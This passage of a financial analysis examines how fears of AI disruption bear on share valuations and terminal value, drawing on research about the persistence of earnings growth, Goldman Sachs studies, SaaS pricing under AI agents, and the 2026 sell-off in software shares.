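| For ten years | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Sales growth did persist, but a company can keep sales rising by cutting prices or opening branches, which may shrink its profit margin. Persistence in earnings growth was almost indistinguishable from luck. Companies that had beaten the median for three years running did so again over the next three years 12.5% of the time, exactly the rate expected by chance. Technology and drug companies did slightly better than chance over five years, at 4.1%, but Chan and colleagues thought their method overstated this group's results. They attribute the lack of persistence in earnings growth to competition, because unusually fast-growing profits attract rivals.

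This makes Goldman's 29% figure for high-growth shares more plausible than it first appears. Investors price these companies on the assumption that they will still be growing faster than others after year ten, but have little historical basis for picking which ones will. They could reasonably lower that growth assumption by a percentage point even without a threat from AI.

Chan and colleagues' data are old, and earnings growth since 1998 has been easier to predict, especially from analysts' forecasts for each of the next few years. But those forecasts reach only about five years ahead, well short of the period that terminal value covers.

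Companies that sell AI have also forecast growth outside the historical range. In autumn 2025, OpenAI projected revenue growth of 108% a year from 2024 to 2029. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) compared this with US public companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion between 1950 and 2024. Those companies' sales grew by an average of 7.0% a year over five years, and none matched OpenAI's projection. In a follow-up, Morgan Stanley noted that past results do not rule out such growth, although most of the fastest growers in history had grown by buying other companies.

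Even if AI companies beat the historical record, a few years of rapid growth would add much less value than a permanent increase in growth. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman warning from November 2025 that markets may treat short-lived profit gains as lasting, although competition often erodes them. The bank estimated that AI could boost US productivity by around 1.5 percentage points over ten years. If profits grew 1.5 points faster for ten years and then returned to 5% growth, the price in the 8% example would rise by about 13%. If investors assumed the faster growth would last forever, the price would double.

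If AI harms a company, a single, lasting drop in payouts can reduce its value as much as permanently slower growth. If rivals take a quarter of its payouts from year eleven onwards and the rest grows at 5% a year as before, terminal value falls by 25% and the price by 19%, the same as when growth slows permanently to 4%. This matters because slow earnings growth did not last much better than fast growth in the evidence on persistence, which on its own seems to make Goldman's scenario unlikely.

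Goldman's sensitivities can therefore also describe a one-time loss of distant profits. To match them, the S&P 500 companies would have to lose about 21% of their payouts after year ten, high-growth companies 35% and low-growth companies 17%. Losses of this size are common among individual companies. In Chan and colleagues' sample, earnings per share at a tenth of the surviving companies fell by at least 3.1% a year over ten years, or at least 27% in total.

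## Whether long-term growth, near-term profits or interest rates move share prices

A one-point cut in long-term growth would lower prices sharply, but prices also move when investors revise their forecasts for next year or change the return they require. Goldman found that long-term growth expectations best explained why some companies have higher multiples than others, while near-term expectations better explained why multiples change from one quarter to the next.

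### Growth inferred from prices

Investors rarely state what they assume about the 2040s, so Goldman inferred it. Implied long-term growth is the growth rate at which a valuation model gives the market price. In the constant-growth formula, it equals the discount rate minus the payout yield. If a share costs $100, will pay $3 next year and has a discount rate of 8%, its implied growth is 5%. If the price rises to $120 and nothing else changes, implied growth rises to 5.5%.

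Implied growth differs from analysts' long-term forecasts, which are explicit estimates for the next full business cycle, or about three to five years. A share price can therefore change, and implied growth with it, while every analyst's forecast stays the same.

### Goldman's two results

Goldman's first result compares companies with one another. GMT Eight reported that a company whose implied growth was one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) higher had a forward P/E about four points, or 0.6 standard deviations, higher. Implied growth had roughly three times the influence of recent earnings growth, balance-sheet strength, company size or earnings stability.

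Goldman found the reverse order when it looked at changes over time. Since 1990, near-term expectations had explained about three times as much of the quarterly variation in multiples as long-term expectations. Risk premia, the extra return investors want for bearing risk, also mattered over short periods.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose two companies pay out 75% of their earnings and investors require an 8% return from each. One grows by 3% a year and trades at 15 times earnings, and the other grows by 5.5% and trades at 30 times. The difference in long-term growth explains the whole gap between the two multiples. But if investors never revise those growth rates, quarterly changes in the share prices come from news about next year's profits or from changes in the required return.

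Long-term growth also differs far more between companies than it changes for the market as a whole, since total profits can't outgrow the economy for long. The three-to-one ratio is an average over about 145 quarters, and in most of them investors had little reason to rethink the distant future, so it is little help in judging a quarter when they do. GMT Eight concluded that a loss of confidence in long-term growth could be hard to reverse, but neither result measures how long such a loss lasts.

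The ratio is also less exact than it sounds, because one event can change both kinds of expectation. In September 2025, Fortune described a scenario in which the hyperscalers cut their investment back to 2022 levels, which would have removed 30% of the $1 trillion in sales growth that Goldman expected from S&P 500 companies the following year. Investors would probably have lowered their long-term growth estimates too, and a statistician would have to decide how much of the fall in prices to attribute to each change.

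### Why the first result is partly circular

Goldman used implied growth to explain forward P/E, but both are calculated from share prices, so some correlation between them was bound to appear.

If investors randomly set the share prices of 500 companies with identical prospects, a valuation model would imply fast growth for the expensive companies and slow growth for the cheap ones. Implied growth would rise with P/E even though the companies did not differ in growth.

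Differences in risk can distort the model's growth estimates in a similar way. If investors require a return of only 7% from a very stable company and expect it to grow by 4%, its payout yield is 3%. A model that applies a discount rate of 8% to every company will produce implied growth of 5%, which is one point too high because the company's required return is lower than 8%.

The comparison with other factors is therefore uneven. Implied growth has a built-in connection to the share price and absorbs whatever else the model leaves out, while recent earnings growth and balance-sheet strength come from company accounts and have no such connection. As a breakdown of prices, Goldman's result still shows that near-term profits and financial strength leave much of the difference between companies' multiples unexplained, but it doesn't show that beliefs about growth cause the rest.

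A test that avoids this problem needs a measure of growth expectations that doesn't come from prices, such as a survey, and a separate measure of the return investors require. Analysts surveyed may still choose whatever growth rate would justify an expensive share's price, so researchers also have to check that forecasts respond to news about profits after allowing for changes in the share price.

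GMT Eight linked the quarterly result to the slow adjustment of long-term forecasts, which suggests that Goldman used analysts' forecasts for that result instead of implied growth. If so, the result is less circular, but slow forecasts also make long-term expectations look less important than they are, because investors may revise their expectations and move prices before analysts update their figures.

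### A century of dividends and returns

Academic research on the question mostly starts from the arithmetic fact that if a share index is expensive relative to its dividends, either the dividends will grow quickly or returns will be low, unless the index keeps getting more expensive forever. Economists can check which of the two has usually followed high valuations.

*Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends* (Campbell and Shiller, 1988) found that US shares tended to deliver low returns after prices were high relative to dividends or earnings. In data from 1871 to 1987, the ratio of dividends to price explained only 3.9% of the variation in real returns over the next year, but 26.6% over the next ten years. A ratio based on average earnings over the previous thirty years explained 56.6% of the variation in ten-year returns. The ten-year percentages are rough, since 117 years contain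 fewer than twelve separate decades. The paper also estimated that yearly returns were two to four times as variable as simple models of discounted dividends implied.

Many economists concluded that changes in discount rates drive the market, but interest rates are only one part of a discount rate, which also includes investors' reward for risk. An earlier paper, *The Dividend-Price Ratio and Expectations of Future Dividends and Discount Factors* (Campbell and Shiller, 1986), tested real interest rates directly. Higher rates should make shares cheaper relative to dividends, which raises the dividend-price ratio. In the main version of the test, the component of the ratio based on interest-rate forecasts had a correlation of −0.14 with the actual ratio, so the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction from the one expected.

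### What forecasters expected at the time

The argument that discount rates move share prices assumes that investors forecast dividends about as well as the data allow, rather than becoming too optimistic when prices are high.

Delao and Myers (2021), in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, replaced that assumption with surveys. They added up analysts' forecasts for S&P 500 companies and took expected returns mainly from a quarterly survey of 200 to 500 chief financial officers. The table gives the percentage of variation in two valuation ratios that growth expectations accounted for.

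| Growth expectations included | Price to dividends, 2003–2015 | Price to earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 39% | 42% (1976–2015) |
| Next two years | 65% | 64% (1985–2015) |
| All future years, estimated | 93% | 63% (1985–2015) |

Expected earnings beyond the second year added nothing to the explanation of share prices. The returns the finance chiefs expected hardly moved and were slightly higher when shares were expensive, so changes in them could not explain high prices.

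These results can be consistent with an index that has 75% of its value more than ten years ahead, because near-term news can change distant profits. In an example from Delao and Myers, dividend growth is ten percentage points lower than expected for one year and then continues as before. Every later dividend is about 10% lower, and so is the price. In such an index, three quarters of that loss would be a loss of terminal value, even though nobody had changed their view of growth after the first year.

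Delao and Myers's earnings results do not carry over neatly to Goldman's multiples because they divided prices by current earnings. When profits collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, that ratio jumped as analysts forecast a rebound, which strengthened the link between the ratio and the forecasts. Forward P/E already has next year's forecast in the denominator. They also stress that their breakdown does not show causes, since something else could move prices and forecasts together.

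A follow-up, *Real Cash Flow Expectations and Asset Prices* (2021), adjusted expected profits for inflation and found that they accounted for 81% of the variation in the price-earnings ratio.

In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2024), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues disputed the emphasis on the near term. They suspected that the apparent role of inflation mostly reflected the 1970s, when inflation was high, and the 1980s, when it fell and shares did well. To find out which expectations went wrong, they used forecasts for S&P 500 companies from December 1981 onwards. Analysts' long-term growth forecasts explained 25% of the variation in returns over the following five years, with high forecasts preceding low returns, while one-year forecasts explained 3%.

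They attribute this to overreaction. After several years of strong earnings, analysts raised their long-term forecasts too far, and both profits and returns then disappointed. The latest revision and the forecast level a year earlier together explained about a quarter of the variation in later forecast errors.

Bordalo and colleagues also tested whether analysts were simply inferring growth from share prices. The forecasts still predicted returns with the price-dividend ratio held constant, and analysts still revised their forecasts in response to earnings news with recent share returns held constant. But the price-dividend ratio alone explained 48% of the variation in five-year returns, and adding the forecasts raised this only to 52%. Bordalo and colleagues expected a small gain, since prices should already reflect investors' beliefs about growth.

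*IBES and Market Returns* (Iachan and Riva, 2024), using data up to 2022, found limited evidence that long-term forecasts predict market returns. The earlier findings weakened when Iachan and Riva added other variables or extended the period. The data that Bordalo and colleagues used cover fewer than eight separate five-year periods, so a few episodes, such as the dot-com boom, strongly influence the results.

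Comparisons between companies provide many more observations. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) revisits an older finding that shares with the most optimistic forecasts of long-term growth earn lower returns than those with the most pessimistic. This supports Goldman's view that beliefs about long-term growth matter for individual share prices, and suggests that investors often pay too much for shares with optimistic forecasts.

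The near-term and long-term results are compatible, since near-term forecasts may track valuations most closely while long-term forecasts contain more of the errors that later hurt investors. None of this research measures beliefs about growth after year ten, so the evidence on terminal value is indirect.

### The fall of 2022 and the repricing of 2026

Interest rates explained little in the long historical record, but they can be the main influence on share prices in a single year. According to *Why AI is not a Bubble*, a Goldman report (Oppenheimer, Bell and Jaisson, 2023), inflation pushed rates up in 2022, and technology shares lost value because so much of their profit lay far in the future. A chart in *2026 Outlook* (Snider and Hammond, 2026) shows that the S&P 500 returned −18% that year. Earnings growth appears to have added about three points, so lower valuations account for the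 whole loss.

Raising the discount rate lowers the share price slightly more than cutting long-term growth by the same amount, because it also reduces the value of the first ten years' payouts. In the example with an 8% discount rate and 5% growth, raising the discount rate to 9% cuts the price by 25%, while lowering growth to 4% after year ten cuts it by 19%.

In 2023 the S&P 500's multiple rose despite higher yields. Oppenheimer and colleagues inferred that investors were assuming much faster growth, which they linked to enthusiasm for AI. This was again an inference from prices, and the multiple could also have risen because investors demanded less reward for risk.

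The software sell-off of early 2026 looked different from 2022. Near-term earnings forecasts held up, and the broad market soon reached a record. A general rise in interest rates should also have hurt other companies with distant profits. The pattern fits a loss of confidence in software firms' long-term growth better than it fits weaker near-term profits or higher interest rates, although investors may also have wanted a higher return for holding shares exposed to AI disruption.

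It is harder to explain why the whole index became cheaper relative to earnings later in the year. The forward P/E of 19 in early autumn was down from 23 a year before, as Financial Express reported, and earnings per share had grown by 26% over the past four quarters, against a 30-year average of 7%. Each of the possible explanations could produce the whole fall in the multiple on its own:

- Investors could regard about a sixth of expected earnings as temporary and pay almost nothing for them, while still paying 23 times the rest.
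- They could expect growth to be about 0.6 percentage points slower forever, in the example that starts with 8% and 5%.
- They could require a return about 0.6 points higher.

Goldman's own forecasts suggest that temporary earnings are at least part of the answer. According to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs Sets 8,700 S&P 500 Target as 2027 Earnings Growth Slows* (2026), the bank expected earnings growth to slow from 36% in 2026 to 11% in 2027 and the boost from AI investment to fade. The ratio of prices to average earnings over ten years, which gives less weight to a single boom, was above 40 in October. It had been that high only once before, at the dot-com peak.

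Implied growth and forward P/E moved in opposite directions. *Goldman: The real AI risk is an earnings bubble, not valuations* (Investing.com, 2026) reports that Oppenheimer's team found technology valuations had fallen while implied growth kept rising. The team also noted that heavy capital spending had reduced the sector's free cash flow, the cash left after investment. This could help explain the divergence if the payouts used in the model fell too. Suppose a company priced at $100 cuts its payout from $3 to $2 to build data centres, and its shares fall to $90. Its payout yield drops from 3% to 2.2%, so at a discount rate of 8% its implied growth rises from 5% to 5.8%. Implied growth rises even though investors are paying less for the company, because they now depend on the data centres to produce the missing cash later.

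## How AI could erode, or strengthen, a software firm's future profits

AI disruption risk is the chance that AI lets new or existing rivals take an established firm's future profits. In an ordinary slowdown, customers postpone purchases and later come back. In the example with an 8% discount rate and 5% growth, a company whose payouts fall 20% short for two years and then recover loses about 1% of its value. Permanently losing a quarter of its payouts from year eleven would lower its value by 19%.

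A separate danger is that the hyperscalers over-invest in AI, spending more on data centres than they ever earn back. Over-investment hurts investors if AI disappoints, whereas disruption hurts established software firms if AI works well. Both could happen together if AI sharply lowers software prices but competition keeps the data centres' owners from earning a good return.

For its March report *Will AI eat software?*, Goldman Sachs (2026) interviewed Gabriela Borges, who covers US software companies for the bank, Rick Sherlund, who runs an investment advisory firm, and Sanjay Poonen, who runs the data security company Cohesity. Borges attributed the 2026 fall in software shares to doubts about terminal value. None of the three expected AI to destroy the software industry, but they disagreed about how well its established firms would cope. All three earn their living from the industry in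 some way, and Goldman disclosed that it seeks business from the companies it covers.

### The bear argument

Most of the firms in question sell software as a service, or SaaS, which customers rent over the internet by subscription. They usually charge per user, or "per seat", so a customer with 500 salespeople pays for 500 accounts, and revenue grows when customers hire. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task with many steps, often by operating other software. Investors who expect agents to damage SaaS firms argue roughly as follows:

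1. AI makes code cheap to write.
2. Cheap code brings in new rivals and lets customers build programs they used to rent.
3. Agents do work that employees used to do, so customers need fewer user accounts.
4. People give instructions to an agent instead of opening the software, so whoever supplies the agent controls the relationship with the customer.
5. Established firms therefore have to accept lower prices and margins for good.

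AI's effect on a software firm's terminal value depends on whether it changes the firm's profits permanently. A firm could lose users to AI agents for several years, then find another way to charge for the same work and be worth about as much as before.

### Cheap code and new rivals

Sherlund estimated that coding makes up only 15% to 20% of the work of creating software for large companies. On that estimate, even free code would cut the cost by at most a fifth. The rest of the work is designing workflows, organising data and deciding who can see information such as payroll records. *AI Is Disrupting Software Companies*, a September 2026 Wall Street Journal column carried by Hindustan Times, added that developers mostly maintain and update existing programs, and that customers who build their own software have to connect it to their other systems.

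These objections rest on the risky assumption that in the late 2030s AI will still be much worse at design and maintenance than at coding. When Poonen asked an AI assistant to build a competitor to his own company, it called this a "tall order" but then broke the job into logical steps. Poonen concluded that it was safest to assume such tools would eventually manage it.

Sherlund counted more than 10,000 AI start-ups with venture funding, all competing for a SaaS market worth about $400 billion a year. He expects them to begin with small customers, as Salesforce and Workday did before they took on the German software company SAP. Small customers are also the ones leaving most visibly. The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* describes Greenleaf Management, a property manager with about 55 employees, which replaced Salesforce's customer database with its own AI-built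 application. Greenleaf saves around $100,000 a year and spends about $300 a month on maintenance.

A large customer matters far more to a vendor's profits. According to PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps*, which summarises The Information's reporting, the drug company Sanofi, with around 75,000 employees, is cutting its use of ServiceNow by 80%. ServiceNow's software runs companies' IT support and other internal processes. Sanofi expects to save at least $10 million a year by giving the work to AI agents.

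Surveys suggest that many companies have tried something similar on a small scale. PYMNTS cites a Retool finding that 35% of large companies had replaced at least one rented program with their own, though Retool sells tools for doing that. *Stop Using The Term “Renewal”*, by the procurement specialist Michael Shields, cites a McKinsey finding that 32% of companies had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build the program with AI. One program is not much for a company that rents dozens, and Shields thinks building often makes no sense.

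Renewals are a better measure because they reflect every reason customers leave. Gross revenue retention is the percentage of last year's subscription revenue that the same customers still pay, ignoring anything extra they buy. Rhomberg (2026), in *SaaS got more efficient in 2025. It also got more fragile*, reports a survey of 342 software firms by the research company Benchmarkit. Median retention fell from 90% in 2022 to 84% in 2025, with four of those six points lost in the last year. At 84%, a firm that sold nothing new would lose half its revenue in about four years, compared with six and a half years at 90%.

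After ten years it would have 17% left at the lower rate and 35% at the higher one. So even before AI, most of a typical software firm's terminal value depended on sales it had not made yet. The largest vendors do better than the survey's median. PYMNTS puts ServiceNow's renewal rate at 97% in early 2026, for example. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that software disruption had been slower than he expected, mainly because people keep buying from the same companies out of habit. That habit probably protects software firms' profits in the 2020s more than their profits in the 2040s.

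### Agents and per-user pricing

Poonen's test for every software company is whether it can sustain its current price per user. A company that can will probably be fine, while one that has to cut its price may survive, but with slower revenue growth and a lower terminal value.

The number of users can fall too. In an example from Bain's *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped and What It Signals*, a customer buys 450 accounts instead of 500 and has an AI agent do the remaining work. Borges doubts that customers can cut accounts and stay as productive unless the software takes over some of the work, which would give the vendor something new to charge for.

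To do so, it may need to price by outcome, so that the customer pays for each finished result, such as a customer-service call that the software resolves. For example, a call centre might pay a software vendor $150 a month for each of its 100 employees, or $180,000 a year. If an AI agent takes over half the work and the centre keeps 50 employees, the vendor's revenue from those subscriptions falls to $90,000, which is all it earns if a rival supplies the agent. If the vendor supplies the agent itself and charges $1 for each of the 120,000 calls the agent resolves in a year, its total revenue rises to $210,000.

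The vendor's profit may not rise even if it wins the work. Conventional software typically leaves 80 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of running it, so the original contract produced $144,000 of gross profit. If the AI developer charges the vendor 40 cents a call, the new arrangement produces the same gross profit on 17% more revenue. Lower AI prices would help, and large customers are already pressing for them. Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* reports that these customers have been renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers.

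Poonen is sceptical of pricing by outcome because results are hard to measure, IT departments have fixed budgets, and the only company he knew of that had made it work was Palantir, which often sells directly to chief executives. Usage is easier to measure, but charging for it makes customers' bills unpredictable, as Tuvey (2026) complains in *Why consumption pricing is breaking SaaS procurement*. Salesforce has also tried agreements that give a customer many products, including agents, for one price, so the customer can move spending from user accounts to AI without leaving.

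Many vendors now combine a fixed fee with a variable one. Thoughtworks' *The future of SaaS in the agentic world* cites research by the advisory firm Teneo, which found that 78% of the US software vendors it tracks had adopted such a mix in 2026, typically with about 30% fixed. Established producers have moved more slowly. In Revenera's *Monetization Monitor Software and AI Pricing Models and Strategies 2027*, 37% of respondents to the question used a mix for their AI features, and 39% included some AI at no extra cost.

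A Revenera survey of 415 producers in June and July 2026 suggests that prices are weakening before user numbers. AI had put downward pressure on prices at 45% of the firms, but only 7% had lost user accounts. In the Benchmarkit survey, existing customers of firms that charged per user spent 2% less in 2025 than the year before, after counting upgrades and departures. Existing customers of firms that charged for usage spent 8% more. Firms that charge for usage may simply sell products in greater demand, so the gap does not prove that changing the pricing model would fix the problem.

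Customer service and human resources are two of the areas where AI agents can most easily replace employees. *The Aggregate Number Is Lying to You* (2026), from the technology research firm IDC, found that software growth in both areas was stagnant in mid-2026. Revenue at LivePerson, which sells customer-service software, fell by 12% in a year. IDC thinks new pricing models may be shrinking per-user revenue faster than AI revenue can replace it. The firm blames vendors' pricing more than any lack of value in their products, which would make the damage easier to repair.

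### Systems of record and the agents above them

A system of record is the database that a company treats as the authoritative source for facts such as what a customer has ordered or what an employee earns. Salesforce stores customer records, Workday stores staff records, and SAP's main product stores accounting and inventory records.

In Goldman Sachs' *Which Software Companies Will Benefit from AI?* (2026), the analyst Matthew Martino explained the fear that AI agents will turn software platforms into passive data stores. A salesperson who asks an agent for a customer's order history never opens Salesforce and may not care which database the answer came from. Gartner (2026) estimated that agents bypassing applications in this way could put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, about 20% of SaaS spending in that market. Established vendors could keep some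 of that spending by supplying the agents themselves.

Borges argued that AI companies will find systems of record hard to replace because copying the data out loses much of its context and the live updates, and because a language model is an expensive and unreliable substitute for fixed rules, such as those that calculate payroll. A later Goldman report, which Open Magazine's *Will AI Replace Enterprise Software?* summarised in July, put more weight on the permissions, audit trails and business rules that surround the data. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, goes further and argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, which makes the customer data inside Salesforce more valuable.

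Vendors have started to charge for access to that data. According to PYMNTS, ServiceNow, SAP and Workday now require outside agents to use metered connections. In December, Salesforce set prices for agents too. MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* explains that some subscriptions include an agent that works for one person, while agents that work across a whole company use paid credits. Salesforce (2026) reported that weekly requests through its connection for outside AI tools had risen more than sixfold in one quarter.

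A vendor can keep charging such a toll only if its customers find it hard to move their records elsewhere. On the same call, Salesforce presented Maestro, a product that helps companies migrate their systems, starting with those leaving ServiceNow. More than 1,000 customers were already testing it. If AI makes it cheap to leave ServiceNow, it will probably make it cheap to leave Salesforce too.

Borges worried more that established firms would keep their databases while new spending went elsewhere than that they would be replaced. A vendor that grows by 3% a year in a market growing by 13% loses half its market share in less than eight years, even if it keeps every customer. The Information's *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn’t Over For Workday* similarly concluded in October that AI probably won't replace Workday but may limit its growth.

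### Whether the market grows fast enough

Lower prices need not reduce profits if customers buy enough additional software. Borges said that optimists about software have to believe the market will grow by more than enough to offset the extra competition. She was confident that the market would grow, because AI is itself software, but much less sure about the competition.

Spending figures support her on growth. In its July forecast, Gartner (2026) expected worldwide software spending to rise by 15.5% in 2026, to $1,468 billion, after a 13.9% rise in 2025. Some of the money may come from non-software budgets. Mondaq's *Takeaways from the Jefferies monthly software valuation update* reports that Rob Bartlett, of the investment bank Jefferies, thinks AI competes mainly with spending on outside services and staff. Companies have always spent several times as much on those as on software.

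Established firms have not clearly shared in the growth. Borges noted in March that the sector's revenue growth had slowed for 14 quarters in a row while the cost of winning new customers rose. She wanted to see better results before calling the fears wrong. The slowdown began in about 2022, well before agents could do much office work, so AI can't be the whole explanation. IDC reported growth of about 13% at 60 listed application vendors in mid-2026, slightly above the 12.1% it had measured for the whole application market in 2025.

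Two of the largest vendors reported mixed results. Salesforce's revenue rose by 13% in the quarter to October, but by only 8% to 9% without Informatica, a data company it had bought. It forecast growth of 8% to 10% for the next quarter. ServiceNow (2026) reported subscription growth of 21% for the quarter to September and raised its year-end target for yearly AI contracts from $1 billion to $1.7 billion. But it expected growth in contracted revenue to slow, partly because some customers had renewed early. Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026) reports that ServiceNow's chief executive conceded that AI products would not really speed up growth until 2027.

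Revenue from AI products is growing fast from a small base. Salesforce's agent platform went from $100 million to $1.5 billion of yearly recurring revenue within 18 months of its launch, as Henriques notes, but that is only about 3% of the company's revenue. Total revenue is a better test of whether AI is adding to a vendor's sales, because AI revenue also rises when customers swap an old subscription for an AI one or when the vendor relabels an old product as AI. Forrester warns in *The Latest Enterprise Software Earnings Reveals CIOs’ Risks And Leverage* that this relabelling is common.

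Margins have so far held up better than the bear argument implies. The median gross margin in the Benchmarkit survey stayed at 80% in 2025, and Salesforce reported a record operating margin in late 2026. However, 41% of the producers in Revenera's survey said the cost of providing AI was reducing their margins.

### A firm that cuts its price by 5% a year

A hypothetical firm can illustrate how Poonen's test translates into terminal value. The firm charges each user $100 a year, spends $70 serving them and pays the remaining $30 to shareholders. Price and cost per user stay flat, the user base grows 5% a year, and investors require an 8% return. As in the earlier example, 75% of the firm's value comes from payments after year ten.

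Then competition forces the firm to cut its price by 5% every year for ten years, after which the price stays at about $60. If each user still costs the firm $70, it loses money on every user. Its future profits therefore depend on how fast it can lower its costs as well as how many users it gains. The table shows the change in terminal value if price and cost per user stop falling after year ten and user growth returns to 5%.

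| Yearly fall in cost per user | Users grow 5% a year | Users grow 8% a year | Users grow 10.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −72% | −64% | −54% |
| 5% | −40% | −21% | about 0% |
| 7% | −13% | +15% | +44% |

If costs fall as fast as prices, the firm has to raise its user growth from 5% to 10.5% to keep its original terminal value. The extra users could be AI agents, as long as the customer pays for them. If user growth stays at 5%, terminal value falls by 40% and the firm's total value by 36%.

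Small differences in cost matter just as much. AI lowers costs by making programmers more productive, but raises them by adding a computing bill for every task. The firms in Benchmarkit's data cut research and development spending from 35% of revenue to 27% in 2025, which Rhomberg attributes partly to AI and partly to ordinary cost-cutting that they can't repeat.

A permanent price war would do far more damage. If the firm cut its price by 5% a year, with costs falling in step and users growing by 5%, its revenue would shrink by 0.25% a year. Terminal value would fall by 79%, and the firm's total value would fall by 65%.

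Sherlund argued that moats, the advantages that protect a firm from competitors, give established firms time but will very likely erode. SAP and Oracle moved late to cloud computing and survived because customers could not easily replace their complicated systems. But delay alone adds little value. If the firm in the example lost 30% of its payouts immediately, its value would fall by 30%. If the same loss came ten years later, its value would still fall by 23%, and after twenty years, by 17%.

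The value of the delay therefore depends mostly on how the firm uses it. Sherlund thinks established vendors have to rebuild their products around language models. He compares those that only add a few AI features to the leading firms of the 1980s and 1990s that could not rebuild around relational databases and lost out to Oracle. Borges is more hopeful. She argues that established firms have the same AI tools as start-ups and can wait to see which new products succeed, then copy or buy them, though she admits that they have not yet shown this widely enough.

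### Which kinds of software are most exposed

In February, Martino complained mainly that investors had applied their fears to the whole sector. He suggested judging each company on six points: whether agents can bypass it, whether it charges per user, whether it owns a system of record, how hard its data is to copy, whether its AI features work, and whether AI makes customers spend more or less on its kind of product. A simple application that charges per user and mainly provides a screen for entering data does badly on most of them.

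Goldman's analysts thought AI could help several other kinds of software, for the reasons in the table.

| Type | Examples | How AI could help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare | Their own devices, networks or installed programs collect data that AI cannot generate | New AI tools take over some tasks, such as scanning code |
| Data infrastructure | Snowflake, MongoDB, Rubrik | Agents create and search more data | Customers move to newer or cheaper platforms |
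| Industry-specific | Guidewire (insurance), Veeva (life sciences) | AI needs specialised records and rules to give reliable answers | Slow vendors end up as mere databases |

By the end of September, investors were making at least some of these distinctions. Mondaq's summary of the Jefferies data shows application software trading at 3.8 times expected revenue and security software at a record 10.4 times. Investors applied their fears too broadly in February, but they could still be right about applications.

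Industry-specific software is the most disputed category. Martino and his colleague Adam Hotchkiss expected it to remain the system of record for its industries. Thoughtworks' *SaaSpocalypse* predicts that large general platforms such as Salesforce and Workday will survive, but that customers will replace specialised products with their own software. An insurer, for example, already knows how insurance works and can now afford to put that knowledge into software. Thoughtworks is a consultancy that builds software for clients, so it would profit from this change. Its argument is most convincing where a product mainly contains its customers' own expertise, and weaker where the product connects many companies. The construction software firm Procore, for instance, gives owners, contractors and subcontractors one shared project record. A single contractor could write a similar program, but would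 still have to persuade the other companies on the project to use it.

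## How software shares fell and partly recovered in 2026

In early 2026 investors sold shares in almost every kind of software company, and only later began to distinguish between them. Published figures for the fall range from 15% to more than 30% because they cover different shares and dates. Most refer to one of three groups of shares. The S&P 500 software and services index contains only large US companies, including IT consultancies such as Accenture. IGV, an iShares exchange-traded fund, holds about 120 North American software shares. Goldman also tracks its own software group, whose members Hammond did not list in the February podcast.

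### From the 2025 peak to the April low

Software shares peaked in autumn 2025 and were already falling fast before the Anthropic release that investors usually blame for the sell-off. IGV lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, The Edge Singapore reported. On 30 January, the last trading day of the month, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. The legal plug-in reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*.

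The selling deepened on Tuesday 3 February. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18% during the day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Goodman gives falls of 14% for RELX, the parent company of LexisNexis, 13% for the publisher Wolters Kluwer and almost 20% for LegalZoom. IGV lost 4.6% that day and the S&P 500 software and services index nearly 4%, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). By Thursday the software and services index had fallen for seven sessions in a row and lost about $1 trillion since 28 January, according to Singh and Ahmed.

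The sell-off had already begun when the plug-ins were released, and they made it worse. The S&P index's losing streak began two days before that, and IGV's began three days before. Hammond also named Google's Genie 3, a model that generates interactive virtual worlds. It set off selling in gaming and advertising shares before the plug-ins came out. Software had also entered the year with extremely high valuations, high growth expectations and a large weight in investors' portfolios, Snider wrote in Goldman Sachs's March report.

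Technology companies' shares, bonds and loans lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value over two days in early February, according to Fortune's *Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026). On 12 February, shares in the advertising-software firm AppLovin fell 19.7% even though it had reported a larger profit than analysts expected, according to Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026).

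Sunil (2026) reported in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* that the S&P index reached its low in April, more than 26% below its late-January level.

| Basket | Period | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGV | January 2026 | −15% | The Edge Singapore |
| Goldman's software group | Start of 2026 to 11 February | about −25% | Goldman Sachs |
| Goldman's software group | October 2025 high to 11 February | more than −30% | Goldman Sachs |
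| IGV | Start of 2026 to 9 March | about −17% | Goldman Sachs |
| IGV | Autumn 2025 high to 9 March | −26% | Goldman Sachs |
| S&P 500 software and services index | Late January to April low | more than −26% | Sunil |
| S&P 500 software and services index | January to late April | about −17% | Reuters |

### What the fall in the multiple implied

The forward P/E of software shares fell from about 35 in late 2025 to about 22 in early March, its lowest since 2014. If earnings forecasts had not changed, prices would have fallen by 37%. They were down only about 26%, so expected earnings must have risen by about 18%.

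Part of that rise is automatic, because a twelve-month forecast moves forward every month, and for a growing company each new month is larger than the one it replaces. Analysts also raised their forecasts after the sector reported double-digit earnings growth and record profit margins for the last quarter of 2025. The 18% is sensitive to rounding, though, and would fall to 11% if the starting multiple were 33 instead of 35.

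In February Hammond said the multiple had dropped from 35 to 20 within a couple of weeks, which is hard to reconcile with his other figures. His software group was down 25% for the year, so a 43% fall in the multiple since January would have required analysts to raise their forecasts by about 31% in six weeks. Snider dates the multiple of 35 to late 2025, which is more plausible.

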